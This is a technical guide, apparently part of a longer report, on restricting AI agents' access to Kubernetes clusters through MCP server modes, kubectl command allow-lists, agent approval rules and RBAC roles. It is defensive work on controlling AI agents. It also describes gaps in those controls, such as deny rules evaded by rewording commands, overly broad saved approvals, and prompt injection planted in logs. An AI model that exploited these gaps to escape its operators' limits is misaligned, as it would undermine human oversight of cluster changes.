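A separate list of tool names can also differ from the tools' annotations. Glama's *kubectl_scale* shows `destructiveHint=true` for the scaling tool, but according to the README, the tool remains available in non-destructive mode. Glama's *exec_in_pod* shows the same annotation for the tool that runs commands inside containers, which was missing from the February list of destructive tools. A client that follows the annotations may therefore warn users about calls that the server's non-destructive mode allows.

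### Filtering both the list and the calls

The server should apply a mode's filter both when the client lists tools (`tools/list`) and when it calls one (`tools/call`). Removing a tool from the list hides it from the model, but only a check on the call stops the server from running it.

A client can call a tool the server doesn't offer without ill intent, for example because its tool list is out of date. Kubernetes-mcp-server can load new settings while it runs and normally notifies clients when its tools change, but its `stateless` option turns those notifications off. If an administrator then switched the server to read-only mode, a client might still have `pods_delete` on its old list, and the server would have to reject any call to it.

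Kubeaid-mcp registers its write tools only if the administrator starts it with `--allow-writes`, so without that option the server can't list or run them. Another server, whose code appears on Glama, puts the check inside the tool. In non-destructive mode, its function for running a command in a pod returns an error before it contacts the cluster. The model may still see such a tool and call it needlessly, but the call does no harm.

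In Red Hat's instructions for OpenShift, a gateway in front of the server removes forbidden tools from the tool list, and a separate policy checks each call. In the instructions' test, a user without the necessary role calls `pods_delete` and receives a 403 error.

### Tools that both read and change

Filtering by tool name works poorly when one tool can both read and write, like `resources_scale` in kubernetes-mcp-server, because the filter has to keep or remove both functions together. Since the tool can modify the cluster, it does not meet the definition of `readOnlyHint=true`, and read-only mode should remove it. The model loses little, because it can still find the number of copies in the deployment's description with `resources_get`. Wrongly labelling the tool read-only would be much worse, because the model could then stop "checkout" by scaling it to zero copies.

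The wrapper can instead check the parameters of each call. The EKS server's `manage_k8s_resource` has an `operation` parameter with the values create, replace, patch, delete and read, and all except read need `--allow-write`. This is more precise, but the wrapper has to interpret the parameters correctly. The tool's annotation must also describe its most powerful operation, so a client may ask for confirmation even for a read.

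Developers can also split the tool in two. Kubernetes-mcp-server does this in its optional tools for Kiali, a program for managing the network connections between services. `kiali_manage_istio_config_read` lists and fetches configuration objects, and `kiali_manage_istio_config` creates, patches and deletes them. Each tool can then have an accurate annotation, and the filter needs to check only the tool's name.

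Some limits have to depend on a tool call's parameters. Kubeaid-mcp's `--protected-context` option names clusters that the model may never change, so the same write tool can work on a test cluster but not on production.

### Two versions of "non-destructive"

The kubernetes-mcp-server documentation classifies deletes and updates as destructive, while mcp-server-kubernetes mainly blocks deletion and lets the model create and update objects. The table follows each project's documented rule.

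| Operation | kubernetes-mcp-server with `disable_destructive` | mcp-server-kubernetes in non-destructive mode |
|---|---|---|
| Delete a pod or deployment | Blocked | Blocked |
| Change an existing deployment | Blocked | Allowed with `kubectl_apply` or `kubectl_patch` |
| Change the number of copies | Blocked | Allowed with `kubectl_scale` |
| Restart "checkout" | Blocked, because it needs an update or a deletion | Allowed with `kubectl_rollout` |
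| Run any kubectl command | No such tool | Blocked, because the command might delete something |

Read-only mode protects existing objects but prevents even a routine restart. Non-destructive mode lets the model repair a deployment, but an update can do as much damage as a deletion. A model could scale the "checkout" deployment to zero or replace its software with a broken version, and customers would be unable to place orders even though the deployment still existed.

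The mcp-server-kubernetes README names the server `kubernetes-readonly` in its example configuration for non-destructive mode, although the model can still create and change objects in that mode. Someone who copies the example might believe they have turned off all writes.

The project's lists of blocked tools also differ. The README lists six, while the February source code has five. The comments in the project's Helm chart, reproduced on Glama, list only four and leave out `node_management`, which can remove all pods from a node. According to the README, `helm_template_uninstall` remains available while `uninstall_helm_chart` is blocked, although both are for uninstalling software. Administrators can avoid relying on these lists by naming each tool they want in `ALLOWED_TOOLS`.

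### Starting a new pod

MCP defines a tool that makes only additive changes as non-destructive (`destructiveHint=false`), a definition reproduced in the source code of kubernetes-mcp-server on Glama. `pods_run` meets that definition because starting a pod adds an object without altering or deleting an existing one, so the tool would remain available with `disable_destructive`.

The README does not give the annotation for `pods_run`, so an administrator should check it in the server's reply to `tools/list`. Adding the tool to `disabled_tools` removes it regardless of its annotation. The generic tool `resources_create_or_update` can also start pods, but it belongs with the destructive tools because it can update existing objects.

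The non-destructive mode of mcp-server-kubernetes still allows new pods, because `kubectl_create`, `kubectl_apply` and the tool for installing Helm charts remain available. Another server, whose code appears on Glama, is stricter and marks its tool for creating resources as destructive.

An additive change can still cause harm. A new pod can use up processing power and memory that the shop needs, or connect to other systems on the network. An administrator who wants the model only to diagnose and restart "checkout" has no reason to let it start pods of its own.

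### Flags and defaults

Some servers allow writes by default and others start in read-only mode, with a setting to change the default in each case.

| Server | Access at the start | Setting that changes it |
|---|---|---|
| kubernetes-mcp-server | Full control | `read_only = true` or `disable_destructive = true` |
| mcp-server-kubernetes | Full control | `ALLOW_ONLY_READONLY_TOOLS=true` or `ALLOW_ONLY_NON_DESTRUCTIVE_TOOLS=true` |
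| mcp-k8s-go | Reads and writes | `--readonly` |
| mcp-kubernetes-server | Reads and writes | `--disable-write` |
| Microsoft's mcp-kubernetes and aks-mcp | Read-only | `--access-level` with `readwrite` or `admin` |
| AWS Labs' EKS server | Read-only, without logs, events or Secrets | `--allow-write` and `--allow-sensitive-data-access` |
| MKP | Read-only | `--read-write=true` |
| kubeaid-mcp | Read-only | `--allow-writes`, plus `--allow-exec` for running commands in containers |

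Red Hat's 2025 guide uses "full control" for the default state of kubernetes-mcp-server, meaning everything that the server's tools and credential allow. The options for mcp-k8s-go and mcp-kubernetes-server, two smaller community projects, come from a June 2026 guide by MCP.Directory. Read-only mode in mcp-k8s-go includes a tool for pod logs, according to a test file on Glama.

The default matters most when someone makes a mistake. If an administrator forgets the option, the model can change the cluster through any of the first four servers, while with the others it only lacks a tool until the administrator adds the option. The February code of mcp-server-kubernetes accepts only the exact value `true` for its two mode settings, so `True` or `1` leaves the mode off.

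Defaults also change between versions. Microsoft's mcp-kubernetes had an optional `--readonly` flag in May 2025, whereas its current version starts in read-only mode.

Hosted servers set the mode in other ways. Google Cloud lists a general address for its Kubernetes service's MCP server, plus one ending in `read-only` and another ending in `delete-tools`. Amazon has a managed EKS server in preview, separate from the AWS Labs program. Users connect to it through a proxy on their own computer, where they can add the `--read-only` option. AWS also has separate permissions for calling read-only tools and tools with write access, so an administrator can withhold the write permission whatever options the user chooses.

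A server that starts in read-only mode may still hold a powerful credential. Stacklok's MKP server offers three tools and leaves out `apply_resource` by default, according to its pkg.go.dev page. But the example in Stacklok's *Kubernetes MCP server guide* gives the server's identity the `cluster-admin` role, which permits every action in the cluster. The guide uses this role for simplicity and recommends a narrower one for production. With the example's role, adding `--read-write=true` would let the model apply changes anywhere in the cluster.

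Red Hat's installation instructions for OpenShift include a command for read-only access that gives the MCP server's identity the cluster's `view` role. The API server enforces that role even if someone later changes the wrapper's settings.

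## Allow-lists of commands, resources and namespaces

Read-only mode can remove a typed tool, but a command tool runs every kubectl operation, so the wrapper has to check each command separately. Administrators may also want limits that no mode offers, such as access to pods but not secrets, or to the namespace "shop" but no other. Wrappers meet both needs with allow-lists, which permit only what is listed, or deny-lists, which permit everything except what is listed.

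### How a wrapper should read a command

Suppose the model proposes this command to restart "checkout":

```text
kubectl -n shop rollout restart deployment/checkout
```

To find out whether it would change the cluster, a wrapper can take six steps:

1. Split the text into arguments. Here they are `-n`, `shop`, `rollout`, `restart` and `deployment/checkout`. Kubectl acts on a list of arguments, so the wrapper should judge the same list. Quotation marks can join several words into one argument, which a plain text search would miss.
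2. Find the operation after any global flags. Kubectl accepts settings such as the namespace before the operation. The flag `-n` takes a value, so `shop` is a namespace and the operation is `rollout`.
3. Read the subcommand. `rollout status` only reports progress, while `rollout restart` changes the deployment.
4. Check the remaining flags, because some of them change what the operation does or where it acts.
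5. Refuse any operation, subcommand or flag that the wrapper does not recognize.
6. Start kubectl directly with the checked arguments, without passing the text to a shell.

The second step requires a table of the flags that take a value. *longline*, a Rust package that matches commands against an allow-list, simply skips any argument that begins with a hyphen. This works for `--namespace=shop get pods`, where the flag and its value form one argument. With `-n shop get pods`, it would stop at `shop` and find no match. In an allow-list, this mistake only blocks a harmless command.

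Many kubectl operations have some subcommands that only read and others that write. In the official Kubernetes command list, `auth can-i` checks whether an action is allowed, while `auth reconcile` updates RBAC rules. `apply view-last-applied` shows an annotation, and `apply set-last-applied` overwrites it. A wrapper that permitted every `auth` or `apply` subcommand would therefore permit writes as well as reads.

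Flags can change what a command does and where it acts. `--dry-run` can turn a change into a trial, `--all-namespaces` widens a request to the whole cluster, and `--context` sends it to a different cluster. Some flags affect the machine where kubectl runs. `kubectl kustomize`, for example, assembles manifests locally and needs no cluster, but four of its flags can run local programs, use the network or read files outside the project's folder. Evaneos' *kubectl-readonly*, which passes only read commands to kubectl, permits `kustomize` but blocks those four flags.

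Besides spelling mistakes, the fifth step covers plugins and the operations and flags that new versions of kubectl add, which an older wrapper doesn't recognize. Kubectl treats any program on the machine whose name begins with `kubectl-` as a plugin, so an unfamiliar operation could be a plugin that does anything its developer chose.

A shell gives special meaning to characters such as the pipe and the semicolon, so one line of text can contain several commands. If the wrapper starts kubectl directly, without a shell, these characters are parts of an argument. In *coding_tools*, Shook (2026) describes a suite of tools for coding agents that works this way. The developer compiled its list of permitted commands into the program, so an agent can't add to the list while the tools run.

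The drawback is that the model can no longer pipe a long log through `grep` to find the errors. A wrapper can provide its own filtering instead. For example, the `get_logs` tool in *Kubernetes read-only MCP server* has parameters for including or excluding lines. Datadog's *Agent Restricted Shell (rshell)* describes another approach. The company's monitoring agent has its own interpreter for shell commands, with a restricted implementation of each one, and never starts the machine's real shell.

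### Matching the start of the text

General-purpose agents often do something simpler and check whether the command starts with a permitted prefix. The entry `kubectl get` permits `kubectl get pods` but not `kubectl delete pod`. Users can write such rules for any program, because the agent doesn't need to parse the program's syntax.

Text matching can treat two commands differently even when they make the same request. The entry `kubectl get` matches `kubectl get pods -n shop` but not `kubectl -n shop get pods`, which lists the same pods. A missed match causes an unnecessary prompt if the entry is on an allow-list, but lets the command through if it is on a deny-list. Anthropic therefore warns users of its coding agent, Claude Code, that a deny rule covers the form of a command that the model usually writes and is not a security boundary around the program.

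The start of a command also shows little about the rest. `kubectl get` can request pods or secrets, and `kubectl apply` can perform a dry run or make a real change. Longer entries help, and Claude Code's documentation advises users to put the wildcard after the subcommand. For example, a rule for `kubectl rollout status *` is much safer than one for `kubectl rollout *`.

Claude Code splits a command line at pipes, semicolons and similar separators, and runs it without a prompt only if its rules permit every part. If it can't parse a command fully, it asks the user. It also asks when a read-only Docker command has a flag that points it at another machine. A kubectl wrapper needs the same caution with `--context`, which can point a command at another cluster.

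Users can also combine the two methods. Evaneos suggests a Claude Code rule that permits any command starting with `kubectl-readonly`. The text rule then only has to match the program's name, and `kubectl-readonly` checks the kubectl arguments. Plain `kubectl` commands still need approval. Evaneos' *agent-callable* extends this to all of the agent's shell commands by checking each one before it runs.

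### Ten commands compared

The table applies the six steps to ten commands. The last column suggests how a wrapper for diagnosis should treat each one.

| Command | What the decision depends on | Main verb and resource | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| `kubectl get pods -n shop` | Operation and resource | list, pods | Permit |
| `kubectl logs checkout-6c9d7b4f58-m2xkq -n shop` | Operation | get, pods/log | Permit if the model may see the log |
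| `kubectl get secret shop-db -n shop -o yaml` | Resource and output format | get, secrets | Refuse |
| `kubectl rollout status deployment/checkout -n shop` | Subcommand | get, list and watch, deployments | Permit |
| `kubectl rollout restart deployment/checkout -n shop` | Subcommand | patch, deployments | Refuse, or ask the user |
| `kubectl apply -f deployment.yaml --dry-run=server` | Flag and its value | create or patch, the types in the file | Permit only if the policy includes trials |
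| `kubectl auth can-i patch deployments -n shop` | Subcommand | create, selfsubjectaccessreviews | Permit |
| `kubectl create token checkout -n shop` | Subcommand | create, serviceaccounts/token | Refuse |
| `kubectl config use-context shop-support` | Subcommand | No request to the API server | Refuse, or use a separate setting |
| `kubectl exec checkout-6c9d7b4f58-m2xkq -n shop -- ls /app` | Operation | create, pods/exec | Refuse |

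A wrapper should not allow a command just because it leaves the cluster unchanged. For example, `kubectl create token checkout` requests a new token for the service account "checkout" and prints it, without changing the account. The token is a credential, and "checkout" may have permissions that the wrapper's own identity lacks.

A wrapper that permits dry runs has to check the value of the `--dry-run` flag as well as its name. With `client`, kubectl prints the object it would send, and with `server`, it requests a server-side dry run. The default, `none`, makes an ordinary change, so the wrapper should accept only `client` and `server`.

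`kubectl get secrets` without an output format prints only each Secret's name, type, age and number of values. Evaneos permits that form and blocks formats that print the values, such as YAML and JSON. It also blocks `get --raw`, which takes an API path instead of a resource name. RBAC can't make this distinction on the API server because it has no separate permission for reading only the names. The credential can still read the values, so the protection works only if every request goes through the wrapper.

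`config use-context` sends nothing to the cluster but edits the kubeconfig file. Evaneos allows it as a read command, while Microsoft's mcp-kubernetes requires write access. Microsoft's choice is safer when an engineer and a model share a computer, because if the model switches the context, the engineer's next command in another window may go to a different cluster. Kubernetes' *kubectl Usage Conventions* advises against relying on the context or other implicit settings in scripts, and a wrapper can follow that advice by adding the context and namespace to every command.

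The `exec` command in the table only lists files, but the wrapper would have to understand the arguments of every program in the container to tell it from a harmful one. Refusing `exec` entirely is more reliable. According to *Tool Calling*, the documentation for k13d, a Kubernetes dashboard with an AI assistant, the dashboard blocks `edit`, `attach`, `port-forward` and interactive `exec` sessions, and the user can't approve them.

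Before connecting a model, an administrator can use the `--readonly-check-ok` option of Evaneos' program to check whether it would allow such commands, without running them.

### Access levels in Microsoft's servers

Microsoft's mcp-kubernetes and aks-mcp apply an access level (`readonly`, `readwrite` or `admin`) to each command. According to its current README, mcp-kubernetes also leaves out tools that the level doesn't allow when it uses its older set of separate tools.

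| Operations in mcp-kubernetes | Lowest level |
|---|---|
| `get`, `describe`, `logs`, `events`, `top` | `readonly` |
| `diff`, `auth can-i`, `config current-context`, `config get-contexts` | `readonly` |
| `create`, `apply`, `patch`, `replace`, `delete` | `readwrite` |
| `scale`, `rollout`, `config use-context` | `readwrite` |
| `cordon`, `drain`, `taint` | `admin` |

The three operations at the `admin` level affect nodes. `cordon` stops Kubernetes from placing new pods on a node, `drain` also removes the pods already there, and `taint` keeps away pods that lack a matching exception.

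To let a model restart the "checkout" deployment, an administrator has to switch from `readonly` to `readwrite`, which also lets the model delete the deployment. Neither server's documentation describes a level that allows changes but not deletion, so `readwrite` is broader than the non-destructive modes of other servers.

The separate tools also classify some operations coarsely. `rollout` belongs to a tool that is available only at the `readwrite` level and above, so a model in read-only mode can't use that tool to run `rollout status`, even though the subcommand changes nothing. The model can get most of the same information from `kubectl get deployment`.

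The diagnostics tool is available at all three levels, and its operations include `exec` and `cp`, which copies files to and from containers. The README does not state whether the server refuses these two at the `readonly` level. Version 0.0.2 from May 2025, on pkg.go.dev, classed both as write operations. An administrator who uses the separate tools should check this on a test cluster before relying on `readonly`.

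Microsoft's aks-mcp documentation groups `readwrite` and `admin` together for `call_kubectl` and describes both as permitting all operations, so the two servers' levels have the same names but may not permit the same operations. In aks-mcp the level also applies to `call_az`, so a single setting allows changes to both the cluster and the Azure account unless the server's Azure role is more restrictive. Microsoft's setup instructions assign the Reader role and suggest the broader Contributor role for `readwrite`.

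Both servers can also offer command tools for other programs, such as Helm and the network software Cilium. These programs have their own operations and flags. A rule for kubectl's `get` and `delete` does not cover `helm upgrade`, so the wrapper must classify each program's commands separately.

### Confirmation in kubectl-ai

Kubectl-ai relies mainly on the user's confirmation before it runs commands that modify resources. The model helps identify those commands. The kubectl tool takes two parameters, the command and `modifies_resource`, which the model sets to "yes", "no" or "unknown".

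Such a label can cover commands that a fixed list omits, but the same model writes both the command and the label. If the model misunderstands a command, or follows an instruction planted in a log, it can get both wrong. A wrapper that collects this label should give more weight to its own parsing of the arguments than to the label, and should treat "unknown" as "yes".

The prompt shows the user the exact command before it runs. For "checkout", the user could see that the command is `rollout restart` and not `delete`, and that it targets the right namespace. This works less well when the command applies a file, because the user also has to read the file.

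The setting `skipPermissions`, off by default, removes the confirmation for commands that modify resources. Google Cloud also documents a `quiet` setting, which runs kubectl-ai without a conversation. Google's *Managing Kubernetes with kubectl-ai, an AI powered Kubernetes Assistant* combines the two in a tutorial. The user asks for a deployment named "nginx" with two copies, and kubectl-ai runs this command immediately:

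```text
kubectl create deployment nginx --image=nginx --replicas=2
```

The request specified the deployment but not the container image, so the model selected an image, and nobody reviewed the selection before the command ran. This hardly matters on a tutorial cluster, but on a production cluster it would let the model determine which software runs.

`skipPermissions` doesn't affect Kubernetes permissions, despite its name. The API server still checks every request against the credential's rights, and safety depends more on those rights once the prompt is gone.

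The k13d assistant asks for approval before every command by default, including reads, but an administrator can turn off the prompt for reads. It puts commands it does not recognize in a separate class, which also needs approval by default. kagent, a system for running AI agents on Kubernetes, sets approval by tool, so no program has to interpret a command line to decide whether to ask. For example, it requires approval to use the tool for applying manifests but not the one for reading logs.

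### HolmesGPT's command rules

HolmesGPT is an open-source agent that investigates faults in clusters and other systems. It can run shell commands, and Holmes' *Bash Toolset* describes how it checks each command against lists of allowed and forbidden prefixes.

The built-in allow-list comes in two sizes. The smaller one, `core`, contains 13 kubectl entries, including `kubectl get`, `kubectl logs` and `kubectl auth can-i`, plus simple text-processing programs. The larger one, `extended`, adds programs that read files, such as `cat` and `find`. The developers recommend `extended` for installations in a container with few files of its own. On an engineer's laptop, the same programs could read private keys.

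HolmesGPT checks each part of a piped command, so `kubectl get pods | grep checkout` needs allow-list entries for both `kubectl get` and `grep`. It always blocks commands nested inside other commands and `sudo`, which runs a command with administrator rights. An administrator can't override these blocks.

`kubectl get` is on the `core` list and covers every resource type, including secrets. The documentation's sample configuration adds deny entries for `kubectl get secret` and `kubectl describe secret`, but whether they block a command depends on how the model words it. If HolmesGPT's own identity has no permission to read secrets, a command to read them fails however it is worded.

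When a command is not on the list, HolmesGPT shows it to the user, who can reject it, approve it once, or approve it and save its prefix to a file that applies in future sessions. A saved prefix can cover more than the user intended. In the documentation's example, the model tries to scale a deployment to three copies, and the prefix HolmesGPT offers to save leaves out the number. If the shop's operator saved such a prefix for "checkout", the model could later scale it to zero without further approval.

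HolmesGPT can also run without anyone to answer prompts. `--bash-always-deny` refuses every unlisted command, and `--bash-always-allow` approves them all. The toolset is now on by default, though earlier Holmes documentation listed it as off for security reasons.

### The order of the rules

Two agents with the same rules can treat a command differently if they check the rules in different orders. Suppose an administrator writes one rule to ask before running any kubectl command and another to allow `kubectl get`. Claude Code checks "ask" rules before "allow" rules, so it prompts for `kubectl get pods`. Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent, which operates cloud systems, checks "allow" rules first and runs the command without a prompt.

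| Agent | Order | When no rule matches |
|---|---|---|
| HolmesGPT | Deny entries limit the allow-list | Asks the user, or refuses with `--bash-always-deny` |
| Claude Code in Manual mode | Deny, ask, allow | Asks the user, except for built-in read-only commands |
| Azure SRE Agent | Deny, allow, ask | Runs the command unless another setting requires approval |

According to Microsoft's *Tool Access Policies*, only an administrator can write the SRE Agent's deny and ask rules, but any user can add an allow rule for one conversation. The allow rule lets that user skip an administrator's ask rule, but not a deny rule. In the agent's autonomous mode, commands that match an ask rule are approved automatically. An administrator who never wants the agent to delete deployments should therefore write a deny rule. Scripts called hooks can override all these rules, including deny rules, but only administrators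 can create them.

The last column of the table matters most for unattended work. According to Anthropic, when Claude Code runs without a user, it by default refuses calls that would need approval, unless a rule or hook allows them. The SRE Agent's rules are optional additions to its other controls, so an empty set of rules adds no restrictions.

### Limits on resource types

Typed servers can also restrict which types of object the model may use. Kubernetes-mcp-server has a deny-list for this, `denied_resources`. Each entry gives a group, a version and a kind. The kind is the type's name as it appears in an object's description, such as `Secret`, while the API server's rules use the resource name, `secrets`. This entry from Kubernetes MCP Server blocks Secrets:

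```toml
[[denied_resources]]
group = ""
version = "v1"
kind = "Secret"
```

The group is empty because Secrets belong to the core group, the oldest part of the Kubernetes API. Deployments belong to the group `apps`. The group is necessary because different software can use the same kind name. For example, Knative, which runs web applications on Kubernetes, has its own `Service`, unrelated to the built-in one. If a cluster offers a type in several versions, the administrator should add an entry for each version.

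The documentation's example also denies access to ConfigMaps and the four resource types that hold RBAC rules. With these entries, the generic tools can't read or change those rules, even if the administrator has left write tools on.

This server has no allow-list of kinds, but an administrator can get a similar result by choosing which tools to enable. If `enabled_tools` contains only `pods_list`, `pods_get` and `pods_log`, the model can only read pods and their logs, because the generic tools that accept other resource types are disabled.

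The read-only server mcp-kubernetes-ro blocks the resource types listed in its `--disabled-resources` option. The option accepts plural names, singular names, kinds and short names, so `cm`, `configmap` and `configmaps` all block ConfigMaps. At startup, the server looks up each name in the cluster's list of resource types, and it does not start if it can't find one. This prevents a common failure of deny-lists, in which a misspelled entry blocks nothing.

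The server also removes the disabled types from `list_api_resources`, the tool that shows the model which types exist. If the model requests a disabled type anyway, it gets an error that identifies the configuration as the reason access is disabled. This is more useful than a vague error because the model can pass the reason on to the operator.

Command tools have to translate names in the same way. `kubectl get` accepts short names and several resource types in one argument, so a wrapper has to resolve every name before checking any against its allow-list. When a command takes a file, the resource types are in the file, so the wrapper has to read it or refuse the command.

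### When a cluster gains a new type

Kubernetes lets other software add custom resource types. Suppose the shop's engineers install a program that manages databases. It adds a type called `DatabaseUser`, whose objects each contain a user name and a password.

A deny-list that names `Secret` doesn't cover a type added later, such as `DatabaseUser`. Once that type exists, the model can read its objects with a generic tool such as `resources_get`, without any change to the wrapper's settings. An allow-list that names pods, deployments and events blocks the new type until an administrator adds it.

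The same applies to changes. Tekton runs a build pipeline when someone creates a `PipelineRun` object, and the pipeline then starts pods. A deny-list that blocks pod creation would not stop the model from starting a pipeline.

An allow-list can block reads that the model needs for a diagnosis. The refused database connection in the "checkout" log might come from a faulty `DatabaseUser`, and a model that can't read that object can't find the fault. But the operator would notice the blocked read and could add the type to the list. A missing deny-list entry produces no error, so the gap can remain for months.

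Lists of risky commands have the same weakness. shellfirm, a program that holds risky shell commands until the user confirms them, has patterns for kubectl operations such as deletion and forced replacement. Such a list helps catch mistakes by people who know the commands, but it can't include operations that a plugin or a later version of kubectl introduces. An allow-list refuses those operations from the start.

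A deny-list is still reasonable on top of an allow-list. For example, an administrator might permit reading in general but exclude secrets. Wrappers with mostly narrow tools can also need a deny-list. According to its pkg.go.dev page, kubeaid-mcp has separate tools for listing pods, deployments and nodes, but its `describe_resource` tool fetches any type of resource, including custom ones.

### Limits on namespaces

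The `--allow-namespaces` option in mcp-kubernetes takes a list of permitted namespaces. If the list is empty, the server permits all namespaces. An administrator could set it to `shop` so that the model can't read other teams' logs. The similar-looking `--namespace` option in mcp-kubernetes-ro only sets a default, and the model can still name another namespace in any call.

For a typed tool with a required namespace parameter, the wrapper compares that parameter with its list. Commands need more work:

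- If the command names no namespace, the wrapper should check the context's default, or add a permitted namespace itself.
- If the command asks for all namespaces, the wrapper should refuse it or send one request for each permitted namespace.
- If the command applies a file, each object in the file can name its own namespace, so the wrapper has to check them all.

Cluster-wide objects, such as nodes, storage volumes and cluster-wide RBAC rules, don't belong to a namespace, so two simple checks handle them badly. A wrapper that checks the namespace only when a request names one allows every request for these objects. If the wrapper instead requires a permitted namespace every time, it blocks all of these requests, and the model can't find out whether "checkout" is restarting because its node has run out of memory.

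A namespace flag doesn't always limit a command to that namespace. Given `kubectl get nodes -n shop`, kubectl ignores the flag and lists all the nodes in the cluster. The wrapper therefore has to check whether a resource type belongs to namespaces. The API server publishes this for every type, and `kubectl api-resources` shows it in the `NAMESPACED` column.

The clearest design has a separate allow-list for cluster-wide types. For the shop, this list might permit only read access to nodes. It should not permit changes to namespaces, because a namespace is itself a cluster-wide object, and deleting "shop" would delete everything inside it, including "checkout".

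The README for mcp-kubernetes does not explain how `--allow-namespaces` treats cluster-wide types or requests for all namespaces. An administrator should test both with harmless reads. The API server can also restrict access to one namespace, and its handling of cluster-wide objects is documented.

### Limits on clusters

Like kubernetes-mcp-server, mcp-kubernetes-ro and kubeaid-mcp let the model choose the cluster by naming a context in each call. Unlike `config use-context`, this doesn't edit the kubeconfig file.

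The `--disable-multi-cluster` option in kubernetes-mcp-server turns off multi-cluster support, so the model works only with the default context. The administrator should check which context that is before starting the server, because a previous user of the kubeconfig file may have switched it to production.

Kubeaid-mcp's `--protected-context` blocks changes and commands inside containers, but not reads. A model could therefore repair a test cluster and read production logs for comparison, but it could also bring confidential production data into the same conversation.

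Protected contexts form a deny-list. If an engineer adds a context for a second production cluster and forgets to list it, the model can change that cluster. An allow-list of writable contexts would leave the new one read-only. Context names are only labels in a local file, and two contexts can point to the same cluster with different users or namespaces. An administrator who protects production this way has to list every context that points to it, or give the wrapper a kubeconfig file that contains none of them.

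## What the API server's own permissions decide

On most clusters, the API server uses RBAC to decide each request, and RBAC works as an allow-list. A Role of about fifteen lines can let a model diagnose "checkout" and do nothing else. However, some permissions that look read-only allow much more than reading.

### How RBAC reaches a decision

According to Kubernetes' *Using RBAC Authorization*, RBAC uses four kinds of object. A Role contains rules for one namespace, and a ClusterRole contains rules that can apply across the cluster. Neither has any effect until a RoleBinding or ClusterRoleBinding grants it to users, groups or service accounts.

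| Binding | Role it grants | Where the permissions apply |
|---|---|---|
| RoleBinding | Role | The binding's own namespace |
| RoleBinding | ClusterRole | The binding's own namespace |
| ClusterRoleBinding | ClusterRole | All namespaces and cluster-wide objects |

Each rule lists verbs, API groups and resources, and can also list the names of individual objects. When a model tries to restart "checkout", the wrapper sends a patch to that deployment, and the API server handles it as follows:

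1. It takes the username and groups that it derived from the credential.
2. It finds the ClusterRoleBindings, and the RoleBindings in "shop", that name this user or one of the groups.
3. It compares the request with each rule in the roles that those bindings grant. A rule matches if it covers the verb, the API group, the resource and, where the rule lists names, the object's name.
4. It allows the request as soon as one rule matches.

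A single rule has to cover the whole request. If one rule allows `patch` on pods and another allows `get` on deployments, the two together don't allow `patch` on deployments.

If no RBAC rule allows a request, the server checks any other authorizer that the cluster uses, and refuses the request if none of them allows it. Kubernetes warns that a cluster running the test mode `AlwaysAllow` alongside RBAC allows every request. Members of the built-in group `system:masters` also bypass RBAC, and deleting bindings doesn't remove their access, so a wrapper's credential should never belong to this group.

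### Permissions only add up

RBAC has no deny rules. An identity has all the permissions its bindings grant, so an administrator can remove a permission only by changing or deleting whatever grants it.

A narrow Role therefore doesn't restrict an identity that already has broad access. If the wrapper uses a cluster administrator's credential, adding a read-only Role changes nothing, which is another reason to give the wrapper its own identity.

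A new service account is a good starting point because it has almost no permissions. Outside the namespace `kube-system`, the default policies let it read only basic information about the API and itself. But it can gain permissions through its groups. For example, every service account in the namespace `shop` belongs to the group `system:serviceaccounts:shop`, so a binding for that group also applies to an account that someone creates later for a model.

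RBAC also limits how identities can extend their own access. An identity that can create roles can include only permissions it already holds, unless it also has the `escalate` verb. Similarly, an identity can grant an existing role only if it already holds that role's permissions or has the `bind` verb.

### A Role for diagnosing "checkout"

In the earlier examples, the wrapper used the identity "support". Here the administrator creates a service account for it named `support-agent`, and writes this Role:

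```yaml
apiVersion: rbac.authorization.k8s.io/v1
kind: Role
metadata:
  name: checkout-diagnosis
  namespace: shop
rules:
- apiGroups: [""]
  resources: ["pods", "events"]
  verbs: ["get", "list"]
- apiGroups: [""]
  resources: ["pods/log"]
  verbs: ["get"]
- apiGroups: ["apps"]
  resources: ["deployments"]
  resourceNames: ["checkout"]
  verbs: ["get"]
```

The first rule lets the model find the failing pod and read the events about it. The second covers logs, which need a separate entry because `pods` doesn't include its subresources. The third covers one deployment by name. A RoleBinding then grants the Role to the service account:

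```yaml
apiVersion: rbac.authorization.k8s.io/v1
kind: RoleBinding
metadata:
  name: checkout-diagnosis
  namespace: shop
subjects:
- kind: ServiceAccount
  name: support-agent
  namespace: shop
roleRef:
  apiGroup: rbac.authorization.k8s.io
  kind: Role
  name: checkout-diagnosis
```

This binding's role can't change after creation, so an administrator who wants a different role has to delete the binding and create another. Kubernetes has this restriction partly so that administrators can let someone manage the list of subjects without letting that person choose what those subjects may do.

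The Role lets the model read every pod and every pod log in "shop", which is more than its name suggests. Listing individual pods in `resourceNames` wouldn't keep working, because the names have to match exactly and a deployment's pods get new names whenever it replaces them. If another team's payment service runs in "shop", the model can read its logs too. Moving "checkout" to its own namespace would solve this.

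The Role also can't cover nodes, because they don't belong to a namespace. If the model needs to check whether a node has run out of memory, the administrator has to write a small ClusterRole with `get` on nodes and grant it with a ClusterRoleBinding.

### Checking the Role with `kubectl auth can-i`

An administrator can test the Role before connecting a model. The option `--as` asks the question on behalf of another identity, which requires permission to impersonate it:

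```text
kubectl auth can-i list pods -n shop --as system:serviceaccount:shop:support-agent
```

The long name is the service account's username. If the account has no other bindings, the answers should be these:

| Question | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `list pods -n shop` | yes | The first rule allows it |
| `get pods --subresource=log -n shop` | yes | The second rule allows it |
| `get deployments/checkout -n shop` | yes | The third rule allows it |
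| `list deployments -n shop` | no | The third rule allows only `get`, and only for "checkout" |
| `patch deployments/checkout -n shop` | no | No rule includes `patch` |
| `get secrets -n shop` | no | No rule includes secrets |
| `create pods --subresource=exec -n shop` | no | No rule includes `pods/exec` |
| `list pods -n billing` | no | The binding applies only in "shop" |

The syntax of the second question matters because `pods/log` means the log subresource in a rule, but in a `can-i` question the part after the slash is an object's name. `can-i get pods/log` would therefore check access to a pod called "log" and return "yes" even if the Role had no rule for logs.

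A "yes" covers authorization only, not admission.

### What the model sees when the server refuses

Suppose the model finds the refused database connection and tries to restart "checkout". The API server rejects the patch with status 403, and an MCP server might return this result:

```json
{
  "isError": true,
  "content": [
    {
      "type": "text",
      "text": "deployments.apps \"checkout\" is forbidden: User \"system:serviceaccount:shop:support-agent\" cannot patch resource \"deployments\" in API group \"apps\" in the namespace \"shop\""
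    }
  ]
}
```

When the API server denies a request for lack of permission, its error message follows a standard pattern. *When Is Read Only Not Read Only* (2024) includes an example. If the wrapper runs kubectl, the message begins with "Error from server (Forbidden)".

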